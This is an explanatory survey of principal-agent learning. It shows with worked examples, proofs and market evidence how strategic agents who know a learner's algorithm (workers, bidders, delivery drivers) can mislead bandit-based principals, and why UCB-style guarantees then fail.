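# Principal-agent learning when a strategic agent knows the learner's algorithm

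## Principals, agents and bandits: the basic model

Principal-agent learning, a field on the border of game theory and machine learning, studies a party that sets terms for someone else without knowing how they will respond, and has to find out by trying. Examples include an employer choosing a bonus scheme, a seller choosing a price, and a tax authority choosing which returns to audit. Economists call the party that sets the terms the principal and the party that responds the agent. A principal-agent problem arises when the two have different interests. For example, an employer wants good work at low cost, while a worker wants pay but prefers less effort.

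The standard model of learning by trial is the multi-armed bandit, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options whose rewards it does not know. Principal-agent learning combines this model with the principal-agent model. The combination is difficult because, unlike a slot machine, a worker or a buyer often has a stake in what the principal believes and may also know how the principal learns.

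### One round of the game

Suppose a project is worth 10 to an employer if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. A worker who makes an effort succeeds 70% of the time, a worker who makes none succeeds 20% of the time, and effort costs the worker 2. The employer cannot observe effort but can promise a bonus b for success. The worker expects 0.7b − 2 with effort and 0.2b without it, so the worker is willing to make an effort once b reaches 4. A bonus of 4 leaves the employer with 0.7 × (10 − 4) = 4.2 on average. A smaller bonus induces no effort and leaves the employer with at most 0.2 × 10 = 2 on average, while a larger one pays the worker more than is needed to induce effort.

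In general, the principal picks terms x, the agent sees x and picks a response y, and then the principal receives a payoff u(x, y) and the agent receives v(x, y). A best response to x is a y that maximises v(x, y). Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, with the principal as leader and the agent as follower. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) gives the examples of a defence force that spreads its guards over several targets before anyone attacks and a seller who names a price before knowing how keen the customer is. The Stackelberg value is the payoff the leader gets from its best choice of x when the follower best-responds, which is 4.2 in the bonus example. At a bonus of exactly 4 the worker is indifferent, and the usual convention breaks such ties in the leader's favour. The convention matters little here, because an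 employer who distrusts it can offer 4.01 and give up only 0.007.

The employer's promise is a commitment, meaning a binding announcement made before the other player chooses. An employer who could set the bonus after the project ended would pay nothing. The worker would foresee this and make no effort, so the employer would earn 2.

A leader can also commit to probabilities. In an example from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a leader has two actions, Up and Down, and announces that it will play Up with probability p. When p is below one half, the follower prefers to respond with Out, which gives the leader 3 + p. When p is above one half, the follower prefers In, which gives the leader only 1 + p. The leader therefore sets p to one half and earns 3.5, assuming the follower breaks the tie by choosing Out. Up is the better action for the leader whatever the follower does,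 but a leader who always played Up would earn only 2, because the follower would respond with In. The follower must be able to observe the commitment, because a secret policy would not influence its response.

It also requires the leader to know the follower's payoffs. The employer used the worker's cost of effort and chances of success to find the bonus of 4. An employer without those numbers has to try out bonuses and watch what happens.

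### The bandit problem

The study of such trials goes back to 1933, when William Thompson was concerned about medical trials that keep assigning treatments blindly while evidence about a drug comes in. Lattimore and Szepesvári, in *Bandit Algorithms*, introduce the problem with a gambling machine that has two levers. After five pulls of each, the left lever has paid $10 twice and the right lever $10 once, so the averages are $4 and $2. Ten pulls remain. The left lever looks better, but after only five pulls, the right one may just have been unlucky. Pulling the lever with the better record is called exploitation, while pulling the other to learn more about it is called exploration, which costs money if the left lever really is better.

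In the basic version, which Slivkins sets out in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), the learner has K options, called arms, and T rounds. Each arm has a fixed reward distribution that the learner does not know. In each round, the learner picks one arm and sees only that arm's reward. A policy is a rule for choosing the next arm based on the arms picked and rewards received so far.

The usual measure of a policy is its regret. If the best arm's average reward is μ*, the regret over T rounds is T × μ* minus the learner's expected total reward. This is a form of hindsight regret, which takes the machine's behaviour as given and measures how much more reward the best single arm would have produced. Taking behaviour as given is harmless with a machine but questionable with an agent who reacts, so theorists have also proposed other kinds of regret. A policy is "no-regret" if its regret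 grows more slowly than T, so that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Total regret can still grow. A regret of √T, for example, is 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, though the regret per round falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

The simplest way to get there is explore-then-commit: try every arm m times, then play the arm with the best average for the rest of the game. (Here "commit" only means that the learner stops experimenting.) For two arms whose means differ by Δ, and rewards no noisier than a standard normal distribution, Lattimore and Szepesvári prove that the regret is at most

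mΔ + TΔ × exp(−mΔ²/4).

The left-hand term is the regret from exploring. The right-hand term is the regret from settling on the wrong arm, multiplied by a bound on the probability of doing so, and it falls quickly as m grows. With T = 10,000 and Δ = 0.1, the best m is about 1,290 and the bound is roughly 170, compared with 1,000 for a learner who always plays the worse arm. However, the best m depends on Δ, which the learner seldom knows. A learner who sets m from T alone can still keep regret to the order of T^(2/3), which is sublinear but worse than √T.

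The upper confidence bound algorithm, UCB, has no separate exploration phase. For each arm, the learner computes an optimistic estimate, which is the arm's average reward plus a margin that shrinks the more the arm is played. The learner then plays the arm with the highest estimate. In Kosoy's version, from *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), the margin for rewards between −1 and 1 is 2√(ln T / n), where n is the number of times the learner has played the arm. Scaled to payouts between $0 and $10, with T = 20, this gives an estimate of $11.74 for the left lever and $9.74 for the right one, so the learner pulls left. If the left lever's average were $4 after five more pulls, its estimate would be $9.47 and the learner would go back to the right lever.

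Kosoy explains that optimism works because either the high estimate is accurate, and the learner is playing a good arm, or it is wrong, and the new reward narrows the margin, which can only narrow so far. The regret of UCB is at most 8√(KT ln T) + 3K. For any policy, there is some set of arms on which its regret is at least √(KT)/10. So if the rewards come from fixed distributions, no policy can improve on UCB in the worst case, except in the logarithm and the constants.

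### The two together

A principal who does not know the agent's payoffs can treat the problem as a bandit, with each possible offer as an arm and the principal's own payoff as the reward. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, describe pricing as a bandit problem in which a seller whose price is refused does not learn whether a lower one would have sold. An employer using explore-then-commit would pay each of several bonuses for a fixed number of months and then keep the one that had done best.

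The repeated game runs for T rounds. In round t, the principal chooses terms x(t) based on H(t−1), the history of earlier offers and responses. The agent sees these terms and chooses a response y(t). Both players then see the result and collect their payoffs. In a sale, the result is the agent's response itself, since the seller sees whether the buyer buys. With a bonus, the principal may see only whether the project succeeded. Haghtalab and colleagues assume that the agent knows both players' payoffs, while the principal knows only its own.

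Many papers also assume that the agent is myopic, meaning that in every round it best-responds to maximise its payoff in that round and ignores the other rounds. The assumption is natural when a new agent arrives each time, as in Slivkins's pricing example, where the customer buys or does not buy "and leaves forever". *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (2026) uses a similar protocol. In each round the leader commits to a mixed strategy, the follower's type is drawn from a fixed distribution, and a follower of that type best-responds. Any given offer then has a fixed distribution of results, just as a lever does. However, the leader's payoff can jump at the point where a follower changes its response, as *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) notes for several myopic followers at once. The employer's payoff, for example, jumps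 from about 1.2 to 4.2 when the bonus reaches 4, so trying a bonus of 3.9 does not reveal that a slightly larger one would be much better.

Often, though, the same agent deals with the learner repeatedly. Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues (2021), in *Learning in repeated auctions*, contrast eBay, where a typical buyer takes part in a few auctions at most, with the exchanges that sell advertising space on websites. On these exchanges, a small number of intermediaries bid for advertisers and meet the same seller billions of times a day. Such a bidder has good reason to consider how today's bid will affect tomorrow's price.

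An agent who does consider this is non-myopic. The standard model gives it a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which is the weight it puts on a payoff one round later. It maximises

v(x(1), y(1)) + γ v(x(2), y(2)) + γ² v(x(3), y(3)) + …

while the principal simply adds up its own payoffs without discounting. With γ at 0 the agent is myopic, and with γ near 1 it is very patient. The discount can stand for impatience: Amin and colleagues mention the advertiser promoting a new film, for whom advertising space bought long after the release is almost worthless. It can equally stand for the risk of dropping out, if the agent stays in the game with probability γ after each round and leaves with probability 1 − γ.

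The sum of the weights over the T rounds, 1 + γ + γ² + …, is the agent's effective horizon, Tγ. It equals (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ). In a long game this is close to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 rounds for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the agent's total discounted payoff is at most Tγ, so the agent can't gain more than Tγ by manipulating the principal. With no discounting, Tγ equals T, and this limit grows with the length of the game.

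In some of the literature, the agent is the learner. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025), for example, studies a principal facing an agent who chooses its strategy based on how often the principal has taken each action. "Learner" therefore means whichever player runs the learning algorithm, usually the principal.

### What it means to know the algorithm

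Before the game begins, the principal announces and commits to a rule A that assigns terms to every possible history, x(t) = A(H(t−1)). UCB and explore-then-commit are examples. The agent then chooses a response plan B that assigns a response to every combination of history and current offer, y(t) = B(H(t−1), x(t)). The agent "knows the algorithm" in the sense that it chooses a plan that maximises its expected discounted payoff against A among all possible plans.

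The principal thus commits to terms before the agent responds in each round, and it commits to A before the agent chooses B for the game as a whole. This makes the repeated game one large Stackelberg game in which the principal's offer is a learning algorithm. The agent can work out what terms each of its possible responses would lead to, and it may benefit from a false response. In *Harnessing the Continuous Structure* (2024), for example, a worker underperforms on low-paying contracts so that the principal will raise the pay.

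Theorists assume that the agent knows the principal's algorithm, although few real sellers publish their pricing code. They do so partly because the assumption is standard in mechanism design, the branch of economics that devises rules for self-interested players. Nedelec and colleagues point out that bidders know an auction's rules before it starts, and that a seller may have to commit to a mechanism for contractual reasons. The assumption is also cautious, because an agent who meets the same principal thousands of times has ample opportunity to work out how it behaves, and a guarantee that relies on secrecy fails once the agent has done so. However, the assumption guards only against agents who pursue their own payoff. An agent who misunderstood the rule, or who would accept a lower payoff to make the principal lose, could do more damage than one who understood it perfectly.

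The rule A may involve chance, so the agent does not have to foresee everything the principal will do. For example, an employer might draw each month's bonus by lot. The agent then knows the odds and sees each bonus when the employer offers it, but it does not know the later draws, so it chooses the plan that does best on average over them. Similarly, the follower in the Up and Down example knew that p was one half but did not know which action would come up.

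## How an agent profits from misleading a predictable learner

A small example with two possible bonuses shows how much an agent can gain by misleading a principal whose algorithm it knows.

### The two-bonus example

An employer hires a worker for 1,000 rounds, each with one project. The project succeeds if the worker makes an effort, which costs the worker 0.2, and fails otherwise. Success is worth 1 to the employer. The employer does not know what effort costs, and is considering two bonuses for success, 0.3 and 0.7. It uses an explore-then-commit algorithm, which offers 0.3 in rounds 1–100 and 0.7 in rounds 101–200, then commits to the more profitable one for the remaining 800 rounds. The worker knows all of this.

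Both bonuses more than cover the cost of effort, so a myopic worker makes an effort in every round. At a bonus of 0.3, the worker gets 0.1 per round and the employer keeps 0.7. At a bonus of 0.7, the worker gets 0.5 and the employer keeps 0.3. By round 200, after 100 rounds at each bonus, the employer has earned 70 from the low bonus and 30 from the high one, so it goes back to the low one.

Now suppose the worker stops making an effort after round 42 and starts again when the bonus rises to 0.7. The employer's profit from the low bonus is then 42 × 0.7 = 29.4, less than the 30 it earns from the high one, so it concludes that 0.7 is the better bonus and pays it until the end. If the worker had succeeded once more at 0.3, the employer would have earned 30.1 from the low bonus and kept it.

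| Rounds | Honest worker's payoff | Employer's payoff, honest worker | Lying worker's payoff | Employer's payoff, lying worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 (bonus 0.3) | 10 | 70 | 4.2 | 29.4 |
| 101–200 (bonus 0.7) | 50 | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| 201–1,000 (bonus the employer chose) | 80 | 560 | 400 | 240 |
| Total | 140 | 660 | 454.2 | 299.4 |

The worker gives up 5.8 in the first 100 rounds and gains 320 in the last 800. The employer loses 360.6, of which 314.2 goes to the worker. The remaining 46.4 is lost to both because 58 projects fail, each of which would have been worth 0.8 after the cost of effort.

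In this field, an agent "lies" or "manipulates" when it gives a response that isn't its best one for the current round in order to change later terms. The worker does this without ever making a false statement.

The employer makes this mistake even though the example has no noise and the sums are correct. More data would not fix it. If each trial lasted 200 rounds instead of 100, the worker could make an effort in 85 of the low-bonus rounds, give up 11.5 and still gain 240 afterwards.

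The same figures describe a pricing problem. Suppose a buyer values a good at 0.8 and a seller tries a price of 0.7 for 100 rounds and then 0.3 for another 100. A purchase at 0.7 gives the buyer 0.1 and the seller 0.7, while one at 0.3 gives the buyer 0.5 and the seller 0.3. Refusing to buy corresponds to making no effort, and a bonus of b corresponds to a price of 1 − b. Results about sellers and buyers therefore also apply to this employer and worker.

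### When a lie pays

So far the worker has valued all rounds equally. With a discount factor γ, a payoff in round t has weight γ^(t−1). Let c(t) be what the agent gives up by lying in round t, and let g(t) be what it gains in a later round t from the better terms. The lie pays if

sum of γ^(t−1) c(t) over the rounds with lies < sum of γ^(t−1) g(t) over the rounds with better terms.

In the example, c is 0.1 in each round the worker refuses to make an effort, and g is 0.4 in each of rounds 201 to 1,000. The weights of rounds m + 1 to n add up to (γ^m − γ^n)/(1 − γ), which gives the following values, discounted to the start of the game.

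| | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the higher bonus in rounds 201–1,000 | 5.36 | 0.35 |
| Cost of refusing in all 100 low-bonus rounds | 6.34 | 4.34 |
| Cost of refusing in the last 58 low-bonus rounds | 2.90 | 1.48 |

At γ = 0.99, discounting shrinks the gain from 320 to 5.36. Refusing in all 100 rounds is no longer profitable, but refusing in the last 58 is. The worker does better by refusing late because later rounds have less weight. Refusing in the first 58 rounds would fool the employer just as well, but the worker would lose 4.42. At γ = 0.98, neither plan is profitable. Refusing in the last 58 rounds breaks even at a γ of about 0.987, or an effective horizon of about 78 rounds.

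The worker's incentive to lie depends heavily on the delay between the lie and the reward. Here the worker must wait through the 100 high-bonus rounds before the lie changes anything. If the employer tried 0.7 first and 0.3 second, the reward would follow immediately after the lie. At γ = 0.98, the worker would then lose 0.20 and gain 0.35 by refusing in the last 58 low-bonus rounds, so even the less patient worker would lie. Some remedies in the literature work by lengthening this delay.

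### Teaching a seller to charge little

The worker in the example exploits one algorithm, but Amin and colleagues give an argument that applies to every no-regret algorithm, including UCB. In their setting, a seller posts a price in each round to a buyer with a fixed value for the good.

Suppose a buyer values the good at 0.8 but accepts only prices of 0.1 or less. An honest buyer with a value of 0.1 would respond the same way, so the seller cannot tell the two apart. The best fixed price against these responses is 0.1. A no-regret seller must earn almost as much as that price would, so it must charge 0.1 or less in nearly all rounds.

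A short calculation shows how long this takes. Let ε be the highest price that the buyer accepts, and let N be the number of rounds in which the seller asks for more. The price ε would have earned εT over the whole game. The seller earns nothing in the N rounds and at most ε in each of the others, so its regret R is at least εN. Therefore

N ≤ R/ε.

If the game lasts a million rounds and the seller's regret is 1,000, the price is above 0.1 in at most 10,000 rounds. In each of the other 990,000 rounds, the buyer gains at least 0.7. The seller's revenue is at most 100,000, while an honest buyer would have paid close to 0.8 in most rounds.

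The bound also shows why a better learner is easier to mislead. Amin and colleagues note that the smaller the seller's regret, the faster it converges to low prices. A seller whose regret was 10,000 instead of 1,000 might take up to 100,000 rounds to come down to the buyer's price. The seller's guarantee still holds, since 0.1 was the best fixed price against the responses it got, but Amin and colleagues call the guarantee "fairly useless" in this situation. They propose comparing the seller's revenue with what it would have earned from an honest buyer instead.

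The buyer has to turn down good offers while the seller is learning, which is not worthwhile for a buyer with a short horizon. Being greedier also slows the process, since the bound on N is ten times as large with ε at 0.01 as with ε at 0.1. The buyer cannot bring the price below the lowest one the seller is willing to try, which is 0.3 in the two-bonus example.

The argument assumes only that the buyer knows the seller is learning from the buyer's responses and will eventually follow them. The buyer doesn't need to know which algorithm the seller uses. Long before learning algorithms existed, workers similarly held back output so that managers would not raise their targets, which economists call the ratchet effect.

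### What knowledge of the algorithm adds

If crude refusal can already work, the benefit of knowing the algorithm in detail is that the agent gives up less payoff when it lies. In the two-bonus example, this knowledge helps the worker in several ways.

The worker knows which observations favour the high bonus. Refusing to make an effort helps the worker only while the bonus is 0.3. Each refusal at 0.7 would cost the worker 0.5 and make the high bonus look worse. Three such refusals would reduce the high bonus's total to 29.1, below the low bonus's 29.4, and the employer would go back to paying 0.3.

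The worker also knows that no response after round 200 can change the bonus, so the worker has no reason to refuse again. A worker who began refusing in round 201 would lose 0.1 per round without raising the bonus. Similarly, Amin and colleagues note that when a seller uses separate exploration rounds, the buyer has no incentive to lie in the rounds that follow them.

Finally, the worker knows that the lie works only with at least 58 refusals. At γ = 0.99, a worker who knows this gains 2.46 by lying, while one who refuses all 100 times to be safe loses 0.98.

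The size of the lie matters differently when the agent responds with a quantity rather than a yes or no. *Learning Against a Strategic Agent in Principal-Agent Games* (Velicheti, Bose and Başar, 2026), an ICLR workshop paper, studies explore-then-commit in a game of this kind. It finds that if the agent is myopic, a principal who learns through repeated interaction can overcome the information rent, which is the loss the principal suffers because the agent knows more. According to *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (Güçlü, Bose and Başar, 2026), the principal's regret over T rounds is of order √T against a myopic agent, but a non-myopic agent may find it worthwhile to force regret that grows in proportion to T, so that the principal's average loss per round never goes away.

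Both papers use the same game. The principal contributes an amount u and the agent an amount v, and both want the total to be close to a target ζ that only the agent knows. Contributing is costly. The agent's cost is

(ζ − u − v)² + v²,

while the principal's is (ζ − u − v)² + 2u² + βv², where β is a known constant. The principal announces in advance how its contribution will depend on the agent's contribution and on its own estimate z of the target. For β = 1.5, the rule is u = (z − v)/3.

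Suppose the target is 1. If the principal knows this, the agent's best response is to contribute about 0.31, and the principal adds about 0.23. If the principal instead believes the target is 3, the agent can contribute nothing and the principal will contribute exactly 1, which meets the true target. The agent would therefore like the principal to believe the target is 3, and can raise the principal's estimate by contributing more than its best response for a while.

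If m is the agent's deviation from its best response, its cost in a round (leaving out a constant for noise) is

(13/9)m² + (1/13)(z − 3ζ)².

The left-hand term is the agent's loss from lying. Because this loss depends on the square of m, it is almost zero for a small lie, while the lie's effect on the estimate is proportional to m. Güçlü and colleagues consider a principal who bases each estimate on the last observation alone. With a target of 1, an agent that deviates by 0.01 loses 0.00014 in the current round and saves about 0.0039 in the next, 27 times as much. In the two-bonus example, by contrast, the agent loses 0.1 with each refusal, and the first 57 refusals have no effect by themselves.

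Güçlü and colleagues then limit the total amount of lying. They give the agent a budget C for the sum of its squared deviations over the game, and prove that the best possible learning rule for the principal has worst-case regret of the order of

max{log T, min{C, T}}.

The principal's regret is small when the agent has only a small budget for lying, but it grows in proportion to T if the budget does. A simple averaging rule achieves this rate even if the principal does not know the budget.

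Their proof relies on imitation, as the argument about the deceptive buyer does. Suppose the principal could accurately distinguish two nearby targets. An agent with one target could then shift all its responses by a constant so that they looked like those of an agent with the other. The principal would infer the other target, and the agent would gain more than it lost by shifting. So no learning rule can be that accurate for both targets while the agents respond in their own interest.

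Manipulation can occasionally help the principal, but the known example depends on a poor learning rule. In this game, a principal who uses only the last observation underestimates a target of 1, with an average estimate of 0.46. An agent with a budget of 0.0003 per round raises the average estimate to 0.48, and the principal's worst-case regret per round falls slightly, from 0.1461 to 0.1457. With a budget of 0.01 per round, that regret rises to 0.1546. A principal with a better estimator would not make the error that the agent corrects here.

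### Agents with rough knowledge

Real agents seldom know the learner's algorithm exactly, but this may not matter much to a patient agent. In the two-bonus example, a worker who does not discount might know only that the employer will try both bonuses and keep one. Refusing in all 100 low-bonus rounds costs this worker 10 and may gain 320, so it is worth trying if the chance of success is better than 1 in 32. At γ = 0.99 the worker has less room for error, but still a fair amount, because refusing in the last 58 rounds is enough and the lie remains profitable for up to 89 refusals. The details of the algorithm matter most to an agent for whom lying is barely worthwhile.

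Agents may also be unsure of their own payoffs. *When the Agent Learns Too* (2023) considers an agent that is still learning what each option is worth to it. Such an agent can choose as if it had learned different values, but the less it knows, the less extra it can extract. *Learning to Incentivize Perfect-Knowledge Agents with Unobserved Rewards* (2023) considers an agent that knows its own values. The most this agent can extract is finite, and it can reach that maximum if it also knows the principal's rewards and the structure of the principal's policy. In both models, an agent that knows less gains less from lying but still has an incentive to lie.

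### Evidence from markets and experiments

Much of the evidence that people respond strategically to algorithms comes from online markets. An early study, *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions* (Edelman and Ostrovsky, 2007), uses bids from Overture, a company that sold advertising links next to search results. The bids cover 1,000 of its top keyword markets from June 2002 to June 2003. Overture used a first-price auction, in which the winner paid its own bid for each click.

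Bids followed a sawtooth pattern in most of these markets. Suppose a click is worth $0.60 to one advertiser and $0.80 to another. The two outbid each other by a cent at a time until the price passes $0.60. The $0.60 advertiser then drops to the minimum bid of about $0.05, the other drops to just above that, and they start outbidding each other again. Many advertisers used software to bid this way automatically.

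To estimate what this cost Overture, Edelman and Ostrovsky took each bidder's highest bid of the week as its true value and calculated what Overture would have earned from an auction in which truthful bidding is optimal. For keywords with at least ten bidders on average, revenue would have been 7% to 9% higher. But across all keywords, the average ratio of the truthful auction's revenue to actual revenue was 0.66. They regard these figures as lower bounds, since a bidder's value may be higher than any bid it made.

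They also checked whether the behaviour continued after later changes to the auctions. In the spring of 2005, they recorded the top advertiser for ten keywords on Google and Yahoo about every seven minutes for almost two weeks. The median time before the top advertiser changed was 14 minutes on both sites, probably too short for changes in the value of a click to be the cause. They had no bid data for this period, so they could not confirm that the advertisers were following the same cycle.

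This is good evidence that bidders do not simply reveal their values, but the bidders were reacting to one another rather than deceiving a seller who was learning from them. Sellers do learn from bids in practice. Nedelec and colleagues describe a field experiment in which Yahoo used past bids to set a minimum price for each keyword. They point out that a bidder who expects this has a reason to bid below its value, even if truthful bidding would be best in a one-time auction of the same kind.

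Delivery drivers provide an example closer to the two-bonus worker. In 2019, two drivers for the American company DoorDash started a campaign called #DeclineNow, which asked drivers to refuse any order that paid less than $7. The campaign's Facebook group had more than 26,000 members when Vice published *Organized DoorDash Drivers’ #DeclineNow Strategy Is Driving Up Their Pay*. The drivers had not seen DoorDash's algorithm, but they had inferred from experience that when a driver declined an order, the app offered it to someone else for slightly more, perhaps an extra $0.25.

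Vice also reported an informal comparison by a group of drivers. Those who declined selectively earned $21.15 an hour before expenses, and those who accepted everything earned $12.41, each over about nine hours of work. The difference is weak evidence of manipulation, because a driver who picks the better orders will earn more even if the algorithm does not react.

*Decline Now* (Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) models the campaign mathematically and identifies two differences from the theory above. In the model, DoorDash's algorithm follows a fixed rule and does not learn. And a driver who declines an order raises the pay only for the next driver, so the strategy has to be collective. The campaign always raises average earnings in the model, but when there are many more drivers than orders, those who take part can end up worse off than if they had not, while others benefit from their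 refusals. The paper also collects 30 cases of people acting together to influence an algorithm, including Uber drivers who logged out at the same time to create an apparent shortage and trigger higher fares.

*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test of whether knowing how an algorithm learns changes people's behaviour. In this laboratory experiment, 750 people listened to songs on a custom-built music player. Half expected to receive personal recommendations at the end, and the other half were told only that the data would help researchers study musical tastes. After a warm-up session, each participant read one of three randomly chosen descriptions of how the algorithm learned what people like.

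A brief description of the algorithm was enough to change how participants behaved. Those who read that it relied mainly on "likes" and "dislikes" used those buttons 1.9 times as much as those who read that it relied mainly on listening time. Participants who expected recommendations also behaved differently on almost every measure from those who did not. The researchers controlled which songs people heard, so differences in the recommendations cannot explain the results.

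The listeners mostly wanted the algorithm to learn their tastes correctly, whereas the worker in the two-bonus example wants the employer to be wrong. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the listeners said they adapt their behaviour to the algorithms they use in everyday life. But some said they hide their tastes, ignoring songs or videos they like so that they aren't shown too many similar ones later.

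## Why the guarantees for stochastic bandits fail

UCB provably keeps regret small whatever the reward distributions are, but one step of the proof relies on an assumption that a strategic agent can violate.

### The step that breaks

*Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) gives the standard version of the proof, for rewards between 0 and 1. In round t, the margin for an option that the learner has tried n times is √(2 ln t / n). Each play of an inferior option adds that option's gap Δ, the difference between the best option's mean reward and its own, to the regret. A bound on the number of such plays therefore gives a bound on the regret.

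The learner plays an inferior option only if its average plus margin is at least as high as the best option's. For that to happen, one of the two averages must have strayed from its true mean by more than its margin, or the inferior option's margin must still be more than half of Δ. The margin is too narrow for that once the learner has played the option 8 ln T/Δ² times. An average can stray that far only by bad luck, and the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound, which limits how far the average of many observations is likely to be from their mean, makes such luck rare. Over the whole game it accounts for at most 4.3 extra plays on average. The expected number of plays of an inferior option is therefore at most

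8 ln T/Δ² + 4.3.

Krishnamurthy (2025) shows in *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis* that the proofs for several relatives of UCB have the same structure. They need only one probabilistic condition, that the averages very probably stay within their margins of the true means. The rest of each proof is arithmetic. Slivkins uses the term "clean event" for the case where every average stays within its margin. Krishnamurthy notes that the argument does not cover adversarial bandits, in which an opponent sets the rewards.

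The condition holds if each option has a fixed mean. Auer and colleagues point out that an option's rewards don't have to be independent, as long as the expected value of the next reward is always the same, whatever the earlier ones were. A slot machine meets this requirement, but the worker in the two-bonus example does not, because the success rate at a bonus of 0.3 was 100% up to round 42 and zero afterwards.

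A worker who behaves more consistently can meet the requirement and still mislead the learner. Suppose the employer uses UCB instead of explore-then-commit, and the worker never makes an effort at the low bonus of 0.3. The low bonus earns the employer exactly 0 every time, so the proof applies unchanged. Over 1,000 rounds, the employer offers the low bonus about 78 times and the high one about 922 times, whereas an honest worker would get the high bonus only about 51 times. The worker's payoff is 461 instead of 120.

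The employer's regret looks small, at about 23 (78 rounds at a loss of 0.3 each), but its profit is 277 instead of 680. By the end, its upper estimate for the low bonus is 0.42, though that bonus would have been worth 0.7 with an honest worker. More rounds would only make the employer more confident in this mistake, because the margin around the average of zero would keep shrinking.

The proof assumes that each option has a fixed mean reward, which the learner can estimate. When a strategic agent produces the rewards, the mean depends on a plan that the agent chose knowing the learner's algorithm.

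### Agents who come only once

Bandit methods can work even when the agent reacts to the terms. One-time buyers, for example, react to the price but gain nothing by refusing a good one, so these methods work as long as the buyers keep coming from the same population.

Robert Kleinberg and Frank Thomson Leighton studied learning from posted prices in *The Value of Knowing a Demand Curve* (2003). In one of their settings, each buyer's value is drawn independently from a fixed distribution that the seller does not know. If D(x) is the probability that a buyer's value is at least x, a price of x earns x × D(x) per buyer on average. Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and Perchet recount in *Dynamic Pricing with Finitely Many Unknown Valuations* (2018) that a seller facing T buyers can run UCB on a grid of about (T/ln T)^(1/4) prices, or about 16 prices for a million buyers.

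The regret is then of order √(T log T) if the revenue curve has a single smooth peak inside the price range. Near such a peak, setting a price a small distance d from the best one lowers revenue by only about d², so a coarse grid is good enough. Without this condition, no seller can guarantee regret below the order of T^(2/3).

If all buyers have the same value, regret can grow as slowly as log log T, which is about 2.6 when T is a million buyers. *Contextual Search in Principal-Agent Games* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes the idea behind the search that achieves this. The seller loses the whole sale if a buyer refuses, but only the difference between the price and the buyer's value if the buyer accepts. The seller therefore raises the price in small steps, and after a refusal searches only between the last accepted price and the refused one.

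Such a seller treats a single refusal as proof that the buyer's value is below the price. A buyer who intended to return could refuse once and never again be offered a price that high. *The Value of Knowing a Demand Curve* therefore does not show what a seller can achieve against such a buyer, and *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) cites the earlier paper's log log T result as one about a truthful buyer.

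### Learning contracts from honest responses

Contracts are harder to learn than prices, because a principal can set a separate payment for each possible outcome. Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong (2026) prove in *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts* that with m outcomes, the best achievable worst-case regret is of order T^(m/(m+1)), up to logarithmic factors. That is T^(2/3) for two outcomes and T^(3/4) for three. The best earlier upper bound for two outcomes was T^(4/5).

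The exponent depends on how many quantities the principal must learn. Adding the same amount to every payment does not change the agent's preferences, so only the m − 1 differences between payments matter. A grid with spacing ε over these differences has about ε^(−(m−1)) points. Over the game, the gaps in the grid add about Tε to the principal's regret, and finding the best point adds about √(Tε^(−(m−1))). These two terms are equal when ε is T^(−1/(m+1)), and each is then T^(m/(m+1)).

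The principal's profit can jump between neighbouring contracts, so an ordinary grid of contracts would not work. Ai and colleagues instead use a grid over combinations of contracts and responses. This works because, when the agent best-responds, raising the payment for one outcome and leaving the others alone never makes that outcome less likely. An agent who lies may or may not break this pattern. For example, a lying worker who makes an effort at a payment of 0.7 but not at 0.3 responds just like an honest worker whose effort costs 0.5.

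Ai and colleagues assume that each round's agent has a type drawn from the same distribution and best-responds to the current contract. The response must not depend on what the learner did earlier, even when the agent is indifferent between two actions. Breaking such ties according to the history would be enough to make the learner's problem non-stationary.

*Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2026) studies agents who choose only whether to make an effort. The principal knows how effort affects the outcomes but not what it costs the agent. If the agents' costs follow an arbitrary sequence fixed in advance, the best achievable regret is of order T^(2/3). If all agents have the same cost, the best achievable regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. Neither rate depends on the number of outcomes. In both cases,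 every agent best-responds in its own round.

The algorithm for a single cost uses binary search. In each test, the principal offers a contract just generous enough to induce effort from agents whose cost is below a certain level, and repeats it until it can tell from the outcomes whether the agents are working. It then discards half of the remaining range of possible costs. Finally, it commits to a contract slightly more generous than its estimate requires, in case the estimate is a little too low.

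The T agents in this model could all be the same person, as long as that person is myopic. The principal repeats each test to guard against chance failures, but a non-myopic person could deliberately refuse to work in every repetition of an early test. The principal would then conclude that effort was expensive, discard the half of the range containing the true cost, and never return to it.

Honest agents can also be hard to learn from. Feng, Ma and colleagues consider agents who receive a share of the reward and whose costs for each action vary with conditions that the principal observes. With three actions and two such conditions, regret can be at least on the order of T^(1/4), compared with log log T when conditions never change. This is because an action the principal needs to learn about may be unattractive to the agent under every contract in most rounds, so the principal has few chances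 to test it.

### Agents who are still learning

The learner can succeed even when the agent's responses depend on the past. *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents* (Liu and Ratliff, 2025) considers an agent, such as an online shopper, who does not know how much it will like each option. The agent keeps a running average of its own rewards from each option, adds whatever the principal offers for choosing that option, and picks the option with the highest total. The principal sees the choice but not the agent's rewards.

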